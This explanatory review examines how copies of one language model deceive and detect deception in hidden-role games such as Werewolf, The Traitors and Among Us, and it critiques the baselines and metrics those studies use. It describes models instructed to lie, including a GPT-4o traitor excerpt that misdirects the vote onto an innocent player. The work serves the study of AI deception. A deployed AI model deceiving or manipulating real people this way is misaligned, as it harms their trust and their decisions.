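# Deception and lie detection among copies of one language model in hidden-role games

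## How hidden-role games work when one model plays every seat

Hidden-role games are party games in which the players belong to secret teams. A small group knows who is on which side and tries to go unnoticed. Everyone else knows only their own role and tries to find that group by talking and voting. The best-known example is Mafia, which Dimitry Davidoff created in 1986 as a psychology student in Moscow. Andrew Plotkin gave it a werewolf theme in 1997, and AI researchers mostly use that version, called Werewolf.

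In the last few years, researchers have begun to have large language models play hidden-role games. A language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, so it can take in the transcript of a debate and write the next speech. The games suit researchers because lying and catching liars both help players win, and because the rules determine who wins. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* introduced Werewolf as a public benchmark, alongside chess.

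Often a single model plays every seat. The liar and the other players then have the same abilities and habits, and differ only in the information the game gives them. Whether the copies fool one another or catch the liar, and whether that balance shifts as models get larger, depends a good deal on the game's rules and on what a study measures.

### One round of Werewolf

Take the eight-player version that Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024), in *Werewolf Arena*, built for language models. It has two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary villagers. The werewolves are the hidden side. The other six, Seer and Doctor included, are the majority side. (Both terms follow *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026).)

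In an example game, the eight players are Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dov, Eli, Fay, Gus and Hana. Ben and Fay are the werewolves, and each knows the other is one. Cleo is the Seer and Gus is the Doctor. The game opens at night, when the werewolves choose Ada as their victim. Gus has to guess whom to protect and picks Dov, so Ada is not saved. Cleo chooses to investigate Ben, and the game master, here a program, privately tells her that Ben is a werewolf. In the morning everybody learns that Ada is dead.

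The seven remaining players debate. Bailis and colleagues cap the debate at eight speeches and make the players bid for each turn to speak, from 0 (happy to listen) to 4 (someone has addressed me and I must respond). The highest bidder speaks, and in a tie the draw favours players whom the previous speaker mentioned. Then all seven vote, and anyone who receives more than half of the votes is exiled. If nobody does, the day ends without an exile. Either way, the next night follows.

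The villagers win when both werewolves are gone. The werewolves win as soon as there are as many of them as other players, because the others can no longer outvote them.

If Cleo speaks up, she could get Ben exiled, but the werewolves will also know whom to kill next, and Ben can claim to be the Seer too.

### The neighbouring games

Avalon has no killing. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which four Good players and two Evil ones go through up to five quests. For each quest, the players propose a small party and vote on it, and the party's members then secretly vote for success or failure. A single vote for failure makes the quest fail, and the first side to win three quests wins the game. This version leaves out Merlin, a Good player in the usual rules who knows who is Evil and must hide that knowledge.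 Failed quests provide a kind of hard evidence that Werewolf lacks. The paper gives an example with five players, two of them Evil, in which a party of Alice and Bob fails and then a party of Carol and Dave fails. Each party must have included one of the two Evil players, so Eve, who was in neither party, is certainly Good.

In Among Us, players move around a map. Crewmates do small jobs in different rooms, while impostors kill crewmates who are in the same room. Whoever finds a body can report it, which starts a meeting and a vote. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) describes a text version played by copies of the model Llama 3.2. In this version, the player with the most votes leaves, even without a majority, and nobody leaves if the vote is tied. Unlike in Werewolf, a witness may contradict a player who lies about where they were,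 and the crew can also win by finishing its jobs, without catching anyone.

Murder-mystery games put a killer among a group of suspects. In scripted versions, each player receives a character and a private account of the evening, and only the killer's account includes the crime. The players question one another, compare clues and usually vote once, at the end. The killer has to keep one story consistent under questioning, while a werewolf has to survive repeated votes.

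Researchers often discuss Diplomacy together with hidden-role games because both mix talk with betrayal, but Diplomacy has no secret team to uncover. Seven players run the great powers of Europe before the First World War, negotiate in private, and then reveal their written orders all at once. Everyone knows who controls each country, but not whether that player intends to keep a promise. The deception therefore concerns intentions, and players discover it when the next set of orders is revealed.

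### What copies share and what they do not

A copy is one running instance of a model. All copies have the same weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to text. They therefore share the same skills, blind spots and manner of speaking. Speaking style can differ between models. Bailis and colleagues noticed that players running on GPT-4 made long, formal speeches full of appeals to consensus, while players running on Gemini 1.5 Pro spoke briefly and were often sarcastic.

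Each copy has its own prompt, the text it receives before it writes. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), a prompt consists of the player's private observation, the public history and the rules. In *SocialGym*, a collection of 22 social games (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), every player gets the same template, with slots for a name, the rules, a goal that depends on the role ("Identify werewolves" for a villager), any secret that comes with the role, and the messages so far. Each message is public, visible to one team, or private to one player, and the program shows it only to the players allowed to see it. For example, only the werewolves see their choice of victim, and only the Seer sees the Seer's result. The copies have no other channel between them, so the copy playing a villager can't see what the copy playing a werewolf is computing,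 even though both are the same model.

Many set-ups also let a copy reason before it speaks, in text that the other players never receive. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), another Werewolf benchmark, calls this text a private scratchpad and logs it for the researchers.

A difference in prompts is enough for one copy to lie to another. Suppose Cleo opens the debate with "I'm the Seer. I checked Ben last night, and Ben is a werewolf." The prompt for the copy in Ben's seat says "you are a werewolf", and the copy might reason privately that Cleo is the real Seer and that a plain denial will not be enough, so it should claim the role itself. It answers publicly, "That's odd, because I'm the Seer, and the player I checked was Cleo. Cleo is the werewolf." The copy in Dov's seat could have written either speech. Its prompt now contains both, with only circumstantial evidence about who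 is lying, such as Ben claiming the role only after he was accused. Then Fay adds, "Cleo was very quick to accuse someone," which is true but misleading. Misleading others through vague, evasive or selective remarks without asserting anything false is called equivocation. Milkowski and Weninger found far more equivocation than outright lying among their Llama copies.

In a same-model game, one model plays every seat on both sides. Many papers call this self-play. Researchers use these games for training as well as testing. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), for example, a single model plays every werewolf and villager and learns from both roles. In a mixed-model game, different models play the two sides or individual seats.

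A same-model win rate measures how well a model lies relative to how well it detects lies, so it may not change if a new version improves equally at both. Rahimirad and colleagues used the same Avalon rules for games between copies of one model and games between different models. A Good team of OpenAI's o4-mini won 50% of its games against an Evil team of its own copies, but only 25% against an Evil team of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's Good team won 70% against its own copies and 90% against o4-mini. Each figure rests on 20 games, so o4-mini's drop is from ten wins to five, which luck could easily produce. Still, both Good teams won less often against DeepSeek-R1's Evil team than against o4-mini's, which neither same-model figure alone would have shown.

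Mixed-model games have their own weakness as a test of lie detection. If one model plays all the werewolves and another plays all the villagers, the villagers can identify werewolves by their style of speech without detecting a lie. Bailis and colleagues suspected something like this because Gemini's villagers seemed to treat GPT-4's wordiness as suspicious, but they had only ten games as evidence. Villagers can't use this cue when every player is a copy of the same model.

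He et al. excluded same-model games from their main tournament. Every model played every other model on both sides of each hidden-role game and received two ratings, similar to chess ratings, one for the majority side and one for the hidden side. They then used same-model games to test whether written advice helps one side against copies that don't have it.

### What the studies measure

The simplest measure is the win rate, the share of games that a side wins. It is useful because it doesn't require interpreting what players meant. But it is the least direct measure of deception, because a side can win for reasons that have nothing to do with lying well.

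Vote accuracy, the share of the majority side's votes that fall on a member of the hidden side, comes closer. It shows whether villagers suspect the right players, even in games they lose. It too needs a comparison with chance, and the accuracy expected from random voting changes during the game. On the first morning of the game above, two of the six players a villager can vote for are werewolves, so a random vote hits one a third of the time. After the werewolves kill a villager that night, a random vote on the second morning hits a werewolf half the time if the village exiled a villager, and a quarter of the time if it exiled a werewolf. In the Werewolf games of He and colleagues, which have fewer players, random voting would put 43% of votes on a werewolf, while villagers played by GPT-5-mini put 77% there.

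Some researchers collect votes more often than the rules require. Bailis and colleagues had every player cast a mock vote after each speech, and kept these votes out of the players' memories so that they could not affect the game. On average, it took between two and five speeches for enough players to agree on whom to exile, which suggests that the rest of the debate often changes little.

The most direct way to measure deception is to label individual statements as deceptive or honest. In WOLF, after each statement, the speaker privately marks whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it was an omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. The other players label the same statement without seeing the speaker's label, and add a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A running score weights the newest judgment at 0.7 and everything earlier at 0.3, so if a player is at 0.2 and an observer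 scores their next remark at 0.9, they move to 0.69. This scheme measures lying and lie detection separately, which counting wins or votes cannot do.

The labels are a problem because only the language model that made a statement judges whether it was deceptive. In Agarwal and colleagues' counts for each role, ordinary villagers marked 107 of their own 150 statements as deceptive, although they had no secret to protect. Werewolves marked 56 of 74, about three quarters, but the abstract gives their deception rate as 31% of turns. The method is more useful than these figures, which are hard to interpret.

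Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tells of a Lying Machine* against treating everything a werewolf says as a lie, because a werewolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken. They compared the language of ordinary werewolves and ordinary villagers in 150 Chinese Werewolf games among 12 models, and they describe what they found as language associated with a role. Word counts can also mislead. The werewolves seemed to use more emotionally heightened language, with a coefficient of +0.139 after adjustment for model and length, but nearly all of that came from one word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". Without it, the coefficient fell to +0.002.

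### What chance alone would give

Suppose the villagers win 40% of their games. Whether that is good depends on what they would win if nobody learned anything from anybody.

A stripped-down version of the game has eight players, two of them werewolves, and no Seer or Doctor. The werewolves kill a villager each night, the group exiles a random player each day, and the werewolves win when they equal the villagers in number. Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, explains why random exile is the right benchmark for a game without information. If the villagers had a cleverer way of voting, the werewolves could vote the same way, and their votes would not give them away. The villagers can counter any clever werewolf strategy by imposing a random exile, as long as they are the majority. Everyone calls out a number, the sum picks a player, and all the villagers vote for that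 player.

After the first night, seven players are alive, two of them werewolves.

The first exile removes a werewolf with probability 2/7. The remaining werewolf's next kill then leaves five players, including the werewolf. The villagers win on the second exile with probability 1/5. Otherwise, another kill leaves three players, and the last exile removes the werewolf with probability 1/3. So if the first exile removes a werewolf, the villagers win with probability 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15.

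The first exile hits a villager with probability 5/7. The next kill leaves five players, two of them werewolves. The villagers must then exile a werewolf, with probability 2/5, because another miss would leave two werewolves against two villagers. The following kill leaves three players, and the villagers must exile the second werewolf, with probability 1/3. Their chance of winning after a first miss is therefore 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15.

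The whole game therefore gives the villagers

2/7 × 7/15 + 5/7 × 2/15 = 24/105 = 8/35,

or about 23%. Andrew Plotkin's *Werewolf Statistics* (1997), a page of simulations from the year the werewolves arrived, has 0.229 for the same case. (Plotkin counts the moderator as a player, so the entry is under nine.)

Adding a villager as a ninth player lowers the villagers' chance of winning to about 16% in Plotkin's simulation. The villagers still get at most three exiles, but they choose from eight, six and four players instead of seven, five and three, so each exile is slightly less likely to remove an opponent. For the same reason, a Doctor who saves only the first night's victim lowers the villagers' chance of winning if exiles are random.

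Bailis and colleagues also ran a simulation with the same eight seats and no exchange of information, and their villagers won 1.2% of 100,000 games. That is about a twentieth of 23%, and the algorithm in their appendix explains the difference. A day can end without an exile, because an exile requires more than half of all the votes. Each player votes independently and at random, except that a werewolf never votes for the other werewolf.

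Seven random votes almost never pile up like that. To exile a particular werewolf on the first day, at least four of the five villagers must happen to name that werewolf, each with a chance of one in six. This works out at about 0.3%, or 0.7% for the two werewolves together. Some player or other goes into exile on about 6% of first days, and it is usually a villager, partly because the werewolves' votes fall only on villagers. In the stripped-down game the first day removes a werewolf 29% of the time. So the simulated villagers lose mainly because they hardly ever exile anyone, while the werewolves go on killing. (There is a Doctor in the simulation, who guesses at random and so rarely gets in the way.)

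Going from 1.2% to 23% only requires the players to agree on any one name. A group of copies could do that without learning anything about who is lying. Bailis and colleagues take the 1.2% to show how much strategic communication matters. In a sense it does, but most people would read that as a claim about persuasion and lie detection, and neither is needed to reach 23%.

In a second simulation they added a Seer who announces every werewolf found, and villagers who always believe it. The villagers then won 100% of the games, which the algorithm as printed cannot produce. The werewolves pick their victim at random from the other six players, and the Doctor's random guess saves that victim one time in eight, so the Seer dies on the first night, before investigating anyone, in 1/6 × 7/8 of games, or about 15%. In those games the village votes at random again and almost certainly loses. Either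 the code behind the figure differed from the printed version or the figure is wrong. A Seer whom everyone believes surely helps the village a great deal, though part of the gain again comes from coordination, since the algorithm exiles the unmasked werewolf without a vote.

With eight players, two of them werewolves, and no information in play, the villagers win 23% or 1.2% of games, depending on how the votes turn into exiles. A win rate therefore needs to be compared with the no-information rate under the same rules. When Bailis and colleagues let models play against their own copies, the villagers won between 40% and 60% of games for most models. These near-even rates are well above both no-information figures, so the villagers probably gained something from the talk, though five games per model is limited evidence.

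With a Seer in the game, an exact baseline is much harder to find, because there are so many ways to use what the Seer learns. *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) gives the first provably optimal strategy for a game with such a role, but only for one mafioso and one Detective, as Mafia players call the Seer. The Detective anonymously sends out a random list of all the other players, encrypted so that the group can reveal only one name at a time. The villagers exile players from the top of the list while the Detective investigates from the bottom. As a result, the Detective never investigates someone who is about to be exiled, the villagers never exile the Detective, and the mafioso doesn't learn who the Detective is. When the Detective finds the mafioso and tells the group, a digital signature proves that the message is genuine, so Ben's trick of claiming the same role would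 fail.

Brand remarks that AI players instead argue much as people do. For games with special roles, the practical substitute is to have players move at random in the same program, as He and colleagues do, and measure how far the rules alone favour one side.

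## The view that models lie better than they detect lies

Researchers who hold this view think that copies of a model mostly fool one another, and do so more as models improve, because a better model gains more skill at deceiving than at detecting deception. If they are right, a village of strong copies would do worse against a werewolf among them than a village of weak copies would.

Curvo (2025) tentatively proposed this view in *The Traitors*, writing that deception skills "may scale faster than detection abilities". Agarwal and colleagues made it the guiding hypothesis of WOLF, partly because of Curvo's results. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) reached much the same conclusion in *Among Us*, based on ratings of 18 models.

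There are some reasons to expect models to lie better than they detect lies. Curvo suggests that stronger models write more persuasively, which helps a liar. Curvo also draws on truth-default theory, a psychological theory that people presume honesty until something makes them doubt it. Curvo thinks models trained on human writing may do the same. Companies also train chat models to be polite, which may make them slow to accuse anyone. But only the point about persuasive writing explains why the gap should grow as models become more capable, since a habit of trust or politeness could make copies gullible at any level of ability.

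### Ten copies, three of them traitors

Curvo's game is close to Werewolf without a Seer or a Doctor. Ten copies of one model play, three as traitors and seven as "faithful" players. At night the traitors confer in private and remove a faithful player. By day the survivors talk in turn and then vote, and the player with the most votes leaves, with ties settled at random. Everyone then learns which side that player was on. The traitors win once there are as many traitors as faithful players. Each copy keeps notes on its suspicions, and the program adds them to that copy's prompt in later rounds.

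The prompts tell traitors to blend in and to "subtly cast suspicion on Faithful players", so the games test how well a model carries out an instruction to deceive, not whether it would deceive without being told to.

Curvo ran ten games each with GPT-4o, its smaller sibling GPT-4o-mini, and DeepSeek-V3. One model filled all ten seats in every game.

| Average over ten games | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
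|---|---|---|---|
| Traitors alive at the end | 93% | 33% | 33% |
| Faithful votes that fell on a traitor | 10% | 55% | 56% |
| Faithful votes that fell on the faithful side's most popular target | 58% | 73% | 83% |
| Faithful players alive at the end | 40% | 29% | 31% |

Curvo does not give the number of wins, but the averages and their spreads nearly determine it. Ten games have thirty traitors, so 93% survival means 28 survived. The standard deviation of 0.13 fits two games that each lost one traitor, not one game that lost two. Every game therefore ended with at least two traitors alive, which under these rules means GPT-4o's traitors won all ten. The 40% survival of the faithful fits the same ten games exactly. It is the highest of the three models' figures only because a quick defeat, after two votes, leaves three of the seven faithful alive. With each of the other two models, ten of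 the thirty traitors survived, and the same calculation gives the faithful four or five wins out of ten.

### Worse than guessing

After the first night, nine players remain. A faithful player can vote for any of the other eight, three of whom are traitors, so a random vote is right 37.5% of the time. If the group then exiles a faithful player and the traitors remove another, a voter has six possible targets, and a random vote is right half the time. The average for a game with two votes is about 44%.

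The code's documentation, TheTraitors' *Game Rules*, puts the first vote before the first night. Each voter would then have nine possible targets at the first vote and seven at the second, so random votes would be correct 33% and 43% of the time. GPT-4o's 10% is far below chance under either order. Curvo's figure is an average over rounds, but even if every correct vote in a two-vote game came in the first round, only about 20% of that round's votes would be correct.

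Luck is not a plausible explanation. The standard deviation across the ten games is 0.09, so the standard error of the average is about 0.03. The other two models' voters were right a little more often than chance, but their results varied so much from game to game that the vote shares alone are weak evidence.

The wins give a different picture. Suppose the group exiled players at random. With probability 1/3, the first exile would remove a traitor, and the next kill would leave five faithful players and two traitors. That is the seven-player position from the Werewolf example, in which the majority side wins 8/35 of games. With probability 2/3, the first exile would miss, and the next kill would leave four faithful players against three traitors. The faithful would then have to hit a traitor three times running, with probability 3/7 × 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/35. Their overall chance is

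1/3 × 8/35 + 2/3 × 2/35 = 4/35,

or about 11%. With odds like that, the faithful would lose all ten games about 30% of the time. So GPT-4o's record of no wins in ten is unremarkable for a group that knows nothing, whereas four or five wins, as with the other two models, would be quite lucky. Only the votes show that GPT-4o's faithful players did something worse than guess.

### What sent the votes astray

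A voter with no information picks a traitor at the chance rate. Voters who do much worse than chance must have some reason to prefer innocent targets, and the traitors may have given them that reason.

Curvo prints part of a GPT-4o game in which Players 0, 1 and 8 are the traitors. In private, Player 0 proposes removing Player 6, who has become more active and may be "picking up on our patterns", and then moving suspicion onto Player 7, who is innocent. They remove Player 6, and the next day Player 0 says that Player 6 may have been on to something and that Player 7's constant agreement looks suspicious. Player 2 agrees. Player 3 questions Player 7's quick agreement and Player 8's silence, and Player 9 wants to look at both. The group then turns on Player 7.

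Curvo lists Player 0's speech among the responses of the faithful, as if they had arrived at the traitors' story by themselves. The numbering shows that a traitor started the story, which makes the excerpt better evidence of successful deception than Curvo's presentation suggests. The deception also took little lying, since Player 0 said nothing plainly false. Two faithful players did mention Player 8, a real traitor, before the group settled on the wrong suspect.

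Players 2, 3 and 9 may have been following one another as much as Player 0. The copies speak in turn and read everything before them, so an early accusation can become the topic for everybody else. GPT-4o's faithful players put 58% of their votes on their side's most popular target, while independent random votes would put roughly 40% there. They agreed more than chance would make them, and usually on an innocent player. When they did vote for a traitor, they seldom did so alone: on Curvo's measure, only 10% of correct votes went against the faithful side's favourite target. (That measure has no value in a round without any correct votes, and Curvo doesn't explain how such rounds count.)

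Bloc voting alone can produce high traitor survival, even if the faithful voters are not gullible. The traitors voted together in every game and had three of the nine votes at the first vote, so their choice would usually leave if the six faithful voters scattered theirs. The traitors could also lower the quality of the next vote without persuading anyone, by removing perceptive players at night, as they did with Player 6. Neither mechanism explains why the remaining voters did worse than chance, but both make the 93% survival rate weaker evidence of good lying than the 10% vote accuracy is.

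The scoring may also be faulty. One of Curvo's metrics, the deception effectiveness score, is the share of rounds in which the group exiles a faithful player with every traitor voting for it. All three models score 1.00, which by the printed formula means that no vote ever removed a traitor. But two thirds of the traitors in the GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 games were eliminated, and only a vote can eliminate them, so the code must have calculated something other than the formula. If a similar error affected vote accuracy, for example by counting dead players among the voters, GPT-4o's figure would be too low. That particular error would not explain how low the figure is, however, since random voting would still score about 30%.

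Other metrics are less informative than you would expect from their names. DeepSeek-V3's 97% rate of vote switching, which Curvo interprets as a sign of volatile trust, could partly be due to players leaving the game. Voters have to name somebody else when their target has just left, and DeepSeek-V3's voters would lose their target most often because they agreed with one another most.

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, partially test this view with GPT-4o. They ran 35 games of Mafia with GPT-4o in all ten seats, two of them mafia. They gave the transcripts, with the roles of voted-out players removed, to a different model, GPT-4-Turbo, and asked it to name the two mafiosi. With one day of discussion, it correctly named at least one in 11 of the 35 games, compared with about 13 expected from random guessing. With three days, it did so in 22 of 32 games.

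Kao and colleagues compare every day with the same random rate of 38%. By the third day, the reader can rule out two players killed at night, which raises the random rate to 46%. The result of 69% is still clearly better. So GPT-4o's mafiosi did leave clues, but the outside reader needed time to find them. In Curvo's games, with three traitors among ten players, the faithful had usually lost after two votes. The first-day result suggests that GPT-4o's talk gives an outsider almost no evidence early in a game, but the shortfall of 11 against 13 is too small to show that the reader was misled.

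### One model out of step

Curvo concludes that more advanced models deceive better and are also easier to deceive. A game among copies of one model cannot establish both, because persuasive traitors and credulous voters would produce the same results. The program allows mixed-model games, in which GPT-4o traitors could face DeepSeek-V3 voters, but Curvo leaves them to future work.

The low traitor survival in other games has a similar problem. Curvo mentions that some models broke character as traitors and defaulted to honesty, but doesn't name the models or count the cases. If these were mostly GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, the faithful in those games may have been able to rely on confessions.

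The claim about scaling depends on how the three models rank. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o make a reasonable pair, a small and a large model from one company, and they differ in the direction the view predicts. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't fit, because its games look almost exactly like GPT-4o-mini's even though it is a very large model that came out some months after GPT-4o and was broadly its equal on standard tests. Curvo at one point describes the difference as one between GPT-4o and "open-weight models", meaning models whose weights anyone can download, but GPT-4o-mini is not open-weight.

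One comparison supports scaling and another goes against it, each with ten games per model. Something specific to GPT-4o, such as its training in tact or its tendency toward consensus, would explain the table just as well as its general ability. Curvo calls the findings preliminary and describes the experiments as demonstrations of the program, and readers should treat them as such.

### WOLF's labels

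Agarwal and colleagues seem to offer firmer numbers. They report that in 100 games of eight-player Werewolf, the werewolves won 70, the villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. They put lie-detection accuracy at 52%. They also cite Curvo's results and earlier work such as Hoodwinked, a murder game in which GPT-4 lied well but detected lies poorly.

They never name the model or models that played, mentioning only "actual language models" and a computer with one graphics processor, so readers can't tell whether the players were copies of one model. Without a comparison between weaker and stronger models, the experiment cannot test the hypothesis that deception scales faster than lie detection. It could at most show that some model deceives better than it detects lies.

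The werewolves' 70 wins don't show that either. WOLF, like Werewolf Arena, requires a majority to exile a player, and a 10% win rate for villagers would be well above the 1.2% that Bailis and colleagues' simulation gave when players exchanged no information.

The remaining figure, 52%, is meant to be the share of listeners' guesses that matched the speaker's own mark. It measures lie detection only if deceptive marks belong mainly to players with something to hide, but ordinary villagers used them nearly as often as werewolves, and so did Seers (74% of statements) and Doctors (69%). A listener who rightly trusts a villager will therefore usually count as wrong, because the villager has marked a cautious or incomplete remark as an omission.

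In Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's Among Us games, by contrast, an outside model judged that majority-side players almost never lied. The games differ, but the contrast suggests that WOLF's speakers applied a very broad idea of deception, perhaps because the program kept asking them about it.

The reported scores mean little because speakers marked so many statements as deceptive. Agarwal and colleagues give a precision of 71–73%, which is how often the speaker agreed when listeners called a statement deceptive. But speakers marked about 72% of all the judged statements as deceptive. A listener who called every statement deceptive, without reading any, would reach the same precision and an accuracy of about 72%, well above the listeners' 52%.

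The published counts add up to 972 correct judgments out of 1,711, which is 57% rather than 52%. They do contain a faint signal, since listeners flagged 57% of the statements that speakers had marked deceptive and 44% of those marked honest. But listeners flagged werewolves' statements (60%) about as often as those of the village's own specialists, the Seers (62%) and Doctors (61%), and flagged ordinary villagers' statements less often (50%). They may have been picking up on the reserve of any player with a secret, on either side.

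It is also unclear how much data there is. Agarwal and colleagues give 7,320 statements in the abstract and 7,230 in the workshop listing. The statements in the table of roles add up to 324, which at the reported average of 32.4 per game would be ten games, not a hundred. Another table, which sorts statements by type of deception, adds up to 710. In it, 60% of statements are labeled honest, although most statements in the other tables are labeled deceptive. The same table shows that listeners flagged 40% of outright fabrications and 51% of honest statements, while the text describes fabrications as the kind of lie that listeners catch more reliably.

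Agarwal and colleagues also report that suspicion of werewolves rose from 52% to about 62% over a game while suspicion of villagers stayed flat. If that is right, it counts somewhat against the view, because listeners improved as evidence accumulated. But in their table of final suspicions, villagers rate werewolves at 46%, below the Seer and the Doctor, so it is hard to know which figure to believe.

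*Triadic Werewolf* (2026), which adds a Jester to the game and also compares speakers' labels with listeners' flags, reports much higher figures than WOLF. Across three models, correct labelling ranged from 80% to 93% for werewolves and from 74% to 90% for villagers. The different game and scoring could explain part of the gap, but WOLF's 52% is not a general ceiling on what models can detect.

### Ratings from mixed games

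The Among Us study is the best of the three for testing a claim about growth, because it has enough models to show a trend. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games, each with two impostors and five crewmates, and filled the seats at random from 18 models available in April 2025. As in SocialGym, they gave each model a separate chess-style rating for each side.

All models start at 1,500. An impostor rated 1,600 against crewmates who average 1,500 has an expected chance of winning of

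1 / (1 + 10^((1500 − 1600)/400)) = 0.64.

A model with an expected 64% chance of winning gains 32 × (1 − 0.64), or about 12 points, if it wins and drops about 20 if it loses. Newer models finished with higher impostor ratings, and models trained to reason at length before answering did especially well. Crewmate ratings did not rise with release date. In another 400 games with Llama 3.3 and the much smaller Phi-4, some of which used only one of the two models, Llama did better as an impostor and Phi-4 did better as a crewmate.

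This is evidence that newer models of that period won more as impostors without winning more as crewmates. It is harder to tell whether they had also fallen behind at detecting lies. A crewmate is one of five, and its four teammates are usually other models, so a good detector can make its case and still lose the vote. An impostor is half of its team, so the same improvement in skill should move the impostor rating more, and the impostor ratings are indeed spread about twice as widely. Better detection would still raise crewmate ratings, but by less, and a small trend is easy to miss with 18 models.

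Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, so the "detection" rating partly measures task completion. In a companion post, also called *Among Us*, the researchers acknowledge that playing a crewmate well is somewhat harder than playing an impostor well, and they rescale their comparison to allow for this. Rescaling makes the two ratings more comparable, but it can't separate skill at spotting lies from skill at finishing tasks.

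The games also mixed different models, so a newer impostor often faced older crewmates. The ratings show that its lies worked on a varied group, but not that they would work on equally new copies of itself. The best evidence about copies therefore remains GPT-4o's strange voting in ten games of The Traitors. GPT-5-mini, a later and smaller OpenAI model, did not vote this way as a villager in He and colleagues' SocialGym, where it voted far better than chance.

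## The view that capable copies expose the liar by pooling what they know

The opposite view is that the majority side can expose the liar by pooling what its members know. In the example game, Cleo has investigated Ben, Gus knows whom he protected, and Dov noticed that Ben claimed to be the Seer only after Cleo accused him. None of them can exile Ben alone, but once they share this information, Ben needs a story that fits all of it. A weak model may lose track of who said what. If a capable one doesn't, the discussion should make liars lose more often among strong copies than among weak ones. In Curvo's games, however, the traitors used the discussion to steer the vote.

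### Ten models against their own copies

The most direct evidence comes from SocialGym, where He and colleagues had each of ten models play five hidden-role games with copies of itself in every seat. Their version of Werewolf has six players: two werewolves, a Seer, two ordinary villagers and a Witch, whose potions can save a victim or kill a player. Resistance is Avalon without special roles, and has five players, two of whom are spies.

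The other three games use a secret word or place. In Spyfall, three of the four players know a location, and the fourth, the Spy, must pretend to know it. In Chameleon, four of the five players know a word and each gives a clue to it, while the Chameleon knows only the category and must bluff. A Chameleon who is voted out can still win by guessing the word. In Undercover, four of the six players receive one word, such as "telescope", and the other two receive a similar one, such as "microscope". Each player then describes their word without saying it.

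| Games won by the hidden side | Werewolf | Resistance | Spyfall | Chameleon | Undercover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 37% | 33% | 33% | 100% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 67% | 23% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 68% | 47% | 97% | 7% |
| Gemma3-27B | 50% | 93% | 23% | 93% | 17% |
| Gemma3-12B | 90% | 88% | 37% | 93% | 18% |
| Gemma3-4B | 77% | 45% | 42% | 92% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67% | 75% | 20% | 92% | 13% |
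| Qwen3-4B | 73% | 48% | 32% | 100% | 45% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58% | 15% | 30% | 93% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% | 100% | 62% | 90% | 53% |

(The number in a Gemma or Qwen model's name is its size in billions of weights.)

Most of these figures are based on 60 games each. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini played only 30 of each game except Resistance, and GPT-5-mini played 30 of Chameleon and 30 of Undercover. For a win rate near 50% over n games, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), which is 13 percentage points for 60 games and 18 for 30. A difference between two models is therefore unlikely to be luck only if it is at least about 18 points when each played 60 games, or about 25 points when each played 30.

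When copies of one model played Werewolf against each other, only GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o lost more games than they won as werewolves. The other eight models' werewolves won between 50% and 90% of their games. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of their games against other models, so they are not simply bad liars.

Within model families, the Werewolf column only partly supports the view. GPT-4o's werewolves won 37 points less than those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which is more than chance would explain. Among the Gemma models, werewolves clearly did worst with the largest model but did best with the middle one, so there is no steady trend with size. The three Qwen3 models don't differ reliably, and villages of the 32-billion-weight model did no better than villages of the 1.7-billion-weight one.

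Undercover shows the clearest improvement with size. The hidden side's share falls from 67% to 17% from the smallest Gemma to the largest, and from 57% to 13% in Qwen3. In the mixed-model tournament, strong models put 90% to 98% of their first-round votes on one of the two odd players out, compared with 40% by chance. They identified these players by comparing descriptions, which is a form of pooling. But no player is told which word is the minority one, so the odd players out may describe their word honestly until they work out that it differs. The game therefore tests whether a group can spot a mismatch more than whether it can catch an informed liar.

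### What the villagers get from talking

In the tournament, GPT-4o's villagers cast 76% of their votes for a werewolf, and GPT-5-mini's cast 77%. Random voting would score 39% to 43%, depending on who is still alive. The four smallest models were not reliably better than chance. Qwen3-1.7B scored 16%, far below chance, partly because He and colleagues count a vote for a dead player as a miss.

The strong models also improved as the game went on, with GPT-5-mini rising from 73% on the first day to 86% on the second. Gemma3-4B fell from 42% to 16%, though the second figure is based on 25 votes.

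GPT-5-mini's 151 votes come from only 27 games, and villagers who have heard the same debate tend to vote alike, so the votes contain less information than 151 independent ones. Even if each game counted as a single vote, 77% would be well above chance. The opponents in the tournament were always other models, but the result also holds against its own copies, where GPT-5-mini put 68% of its votes on a werewolf.

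To find out how much of this came from talking, He and colleagues replayed 270 mixed-model Werewolf games with the same models, seats, roles and initial deals but no discussion phase. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96% of their games with discussion and 30% without it. Across all ten models, the werewolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%. The share of votes that villagers other than the Seer cast against a werewolf fell from 53% to 40%, about what random voting would give. The Seer still cast 60% of its votes against a werewolf but had no way to tell the other villagers what it knew.

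Models reason as they write, so removing the discussion also removes a chance to think. In a third set of games, each player therefore had a private turn to reason in place of each speech. GPT-5-mini's villagers won only 22% of those games, so they needed to hear from the other players.

The 73% is also a useful baseline for how often werewolves win under these rules when most villagers vote blindly. Werewolves from the four smallest models won 57% to 77% of games against their own copies, which takes no skill at lying. Some had very little skill. Qwen3-1.7B's werewolves, for example, cast 36% of their votes in the tournament against their own partner. Gemma3-12B's 90% is harder to explain, because its villagers voted better than chance in the tournament.

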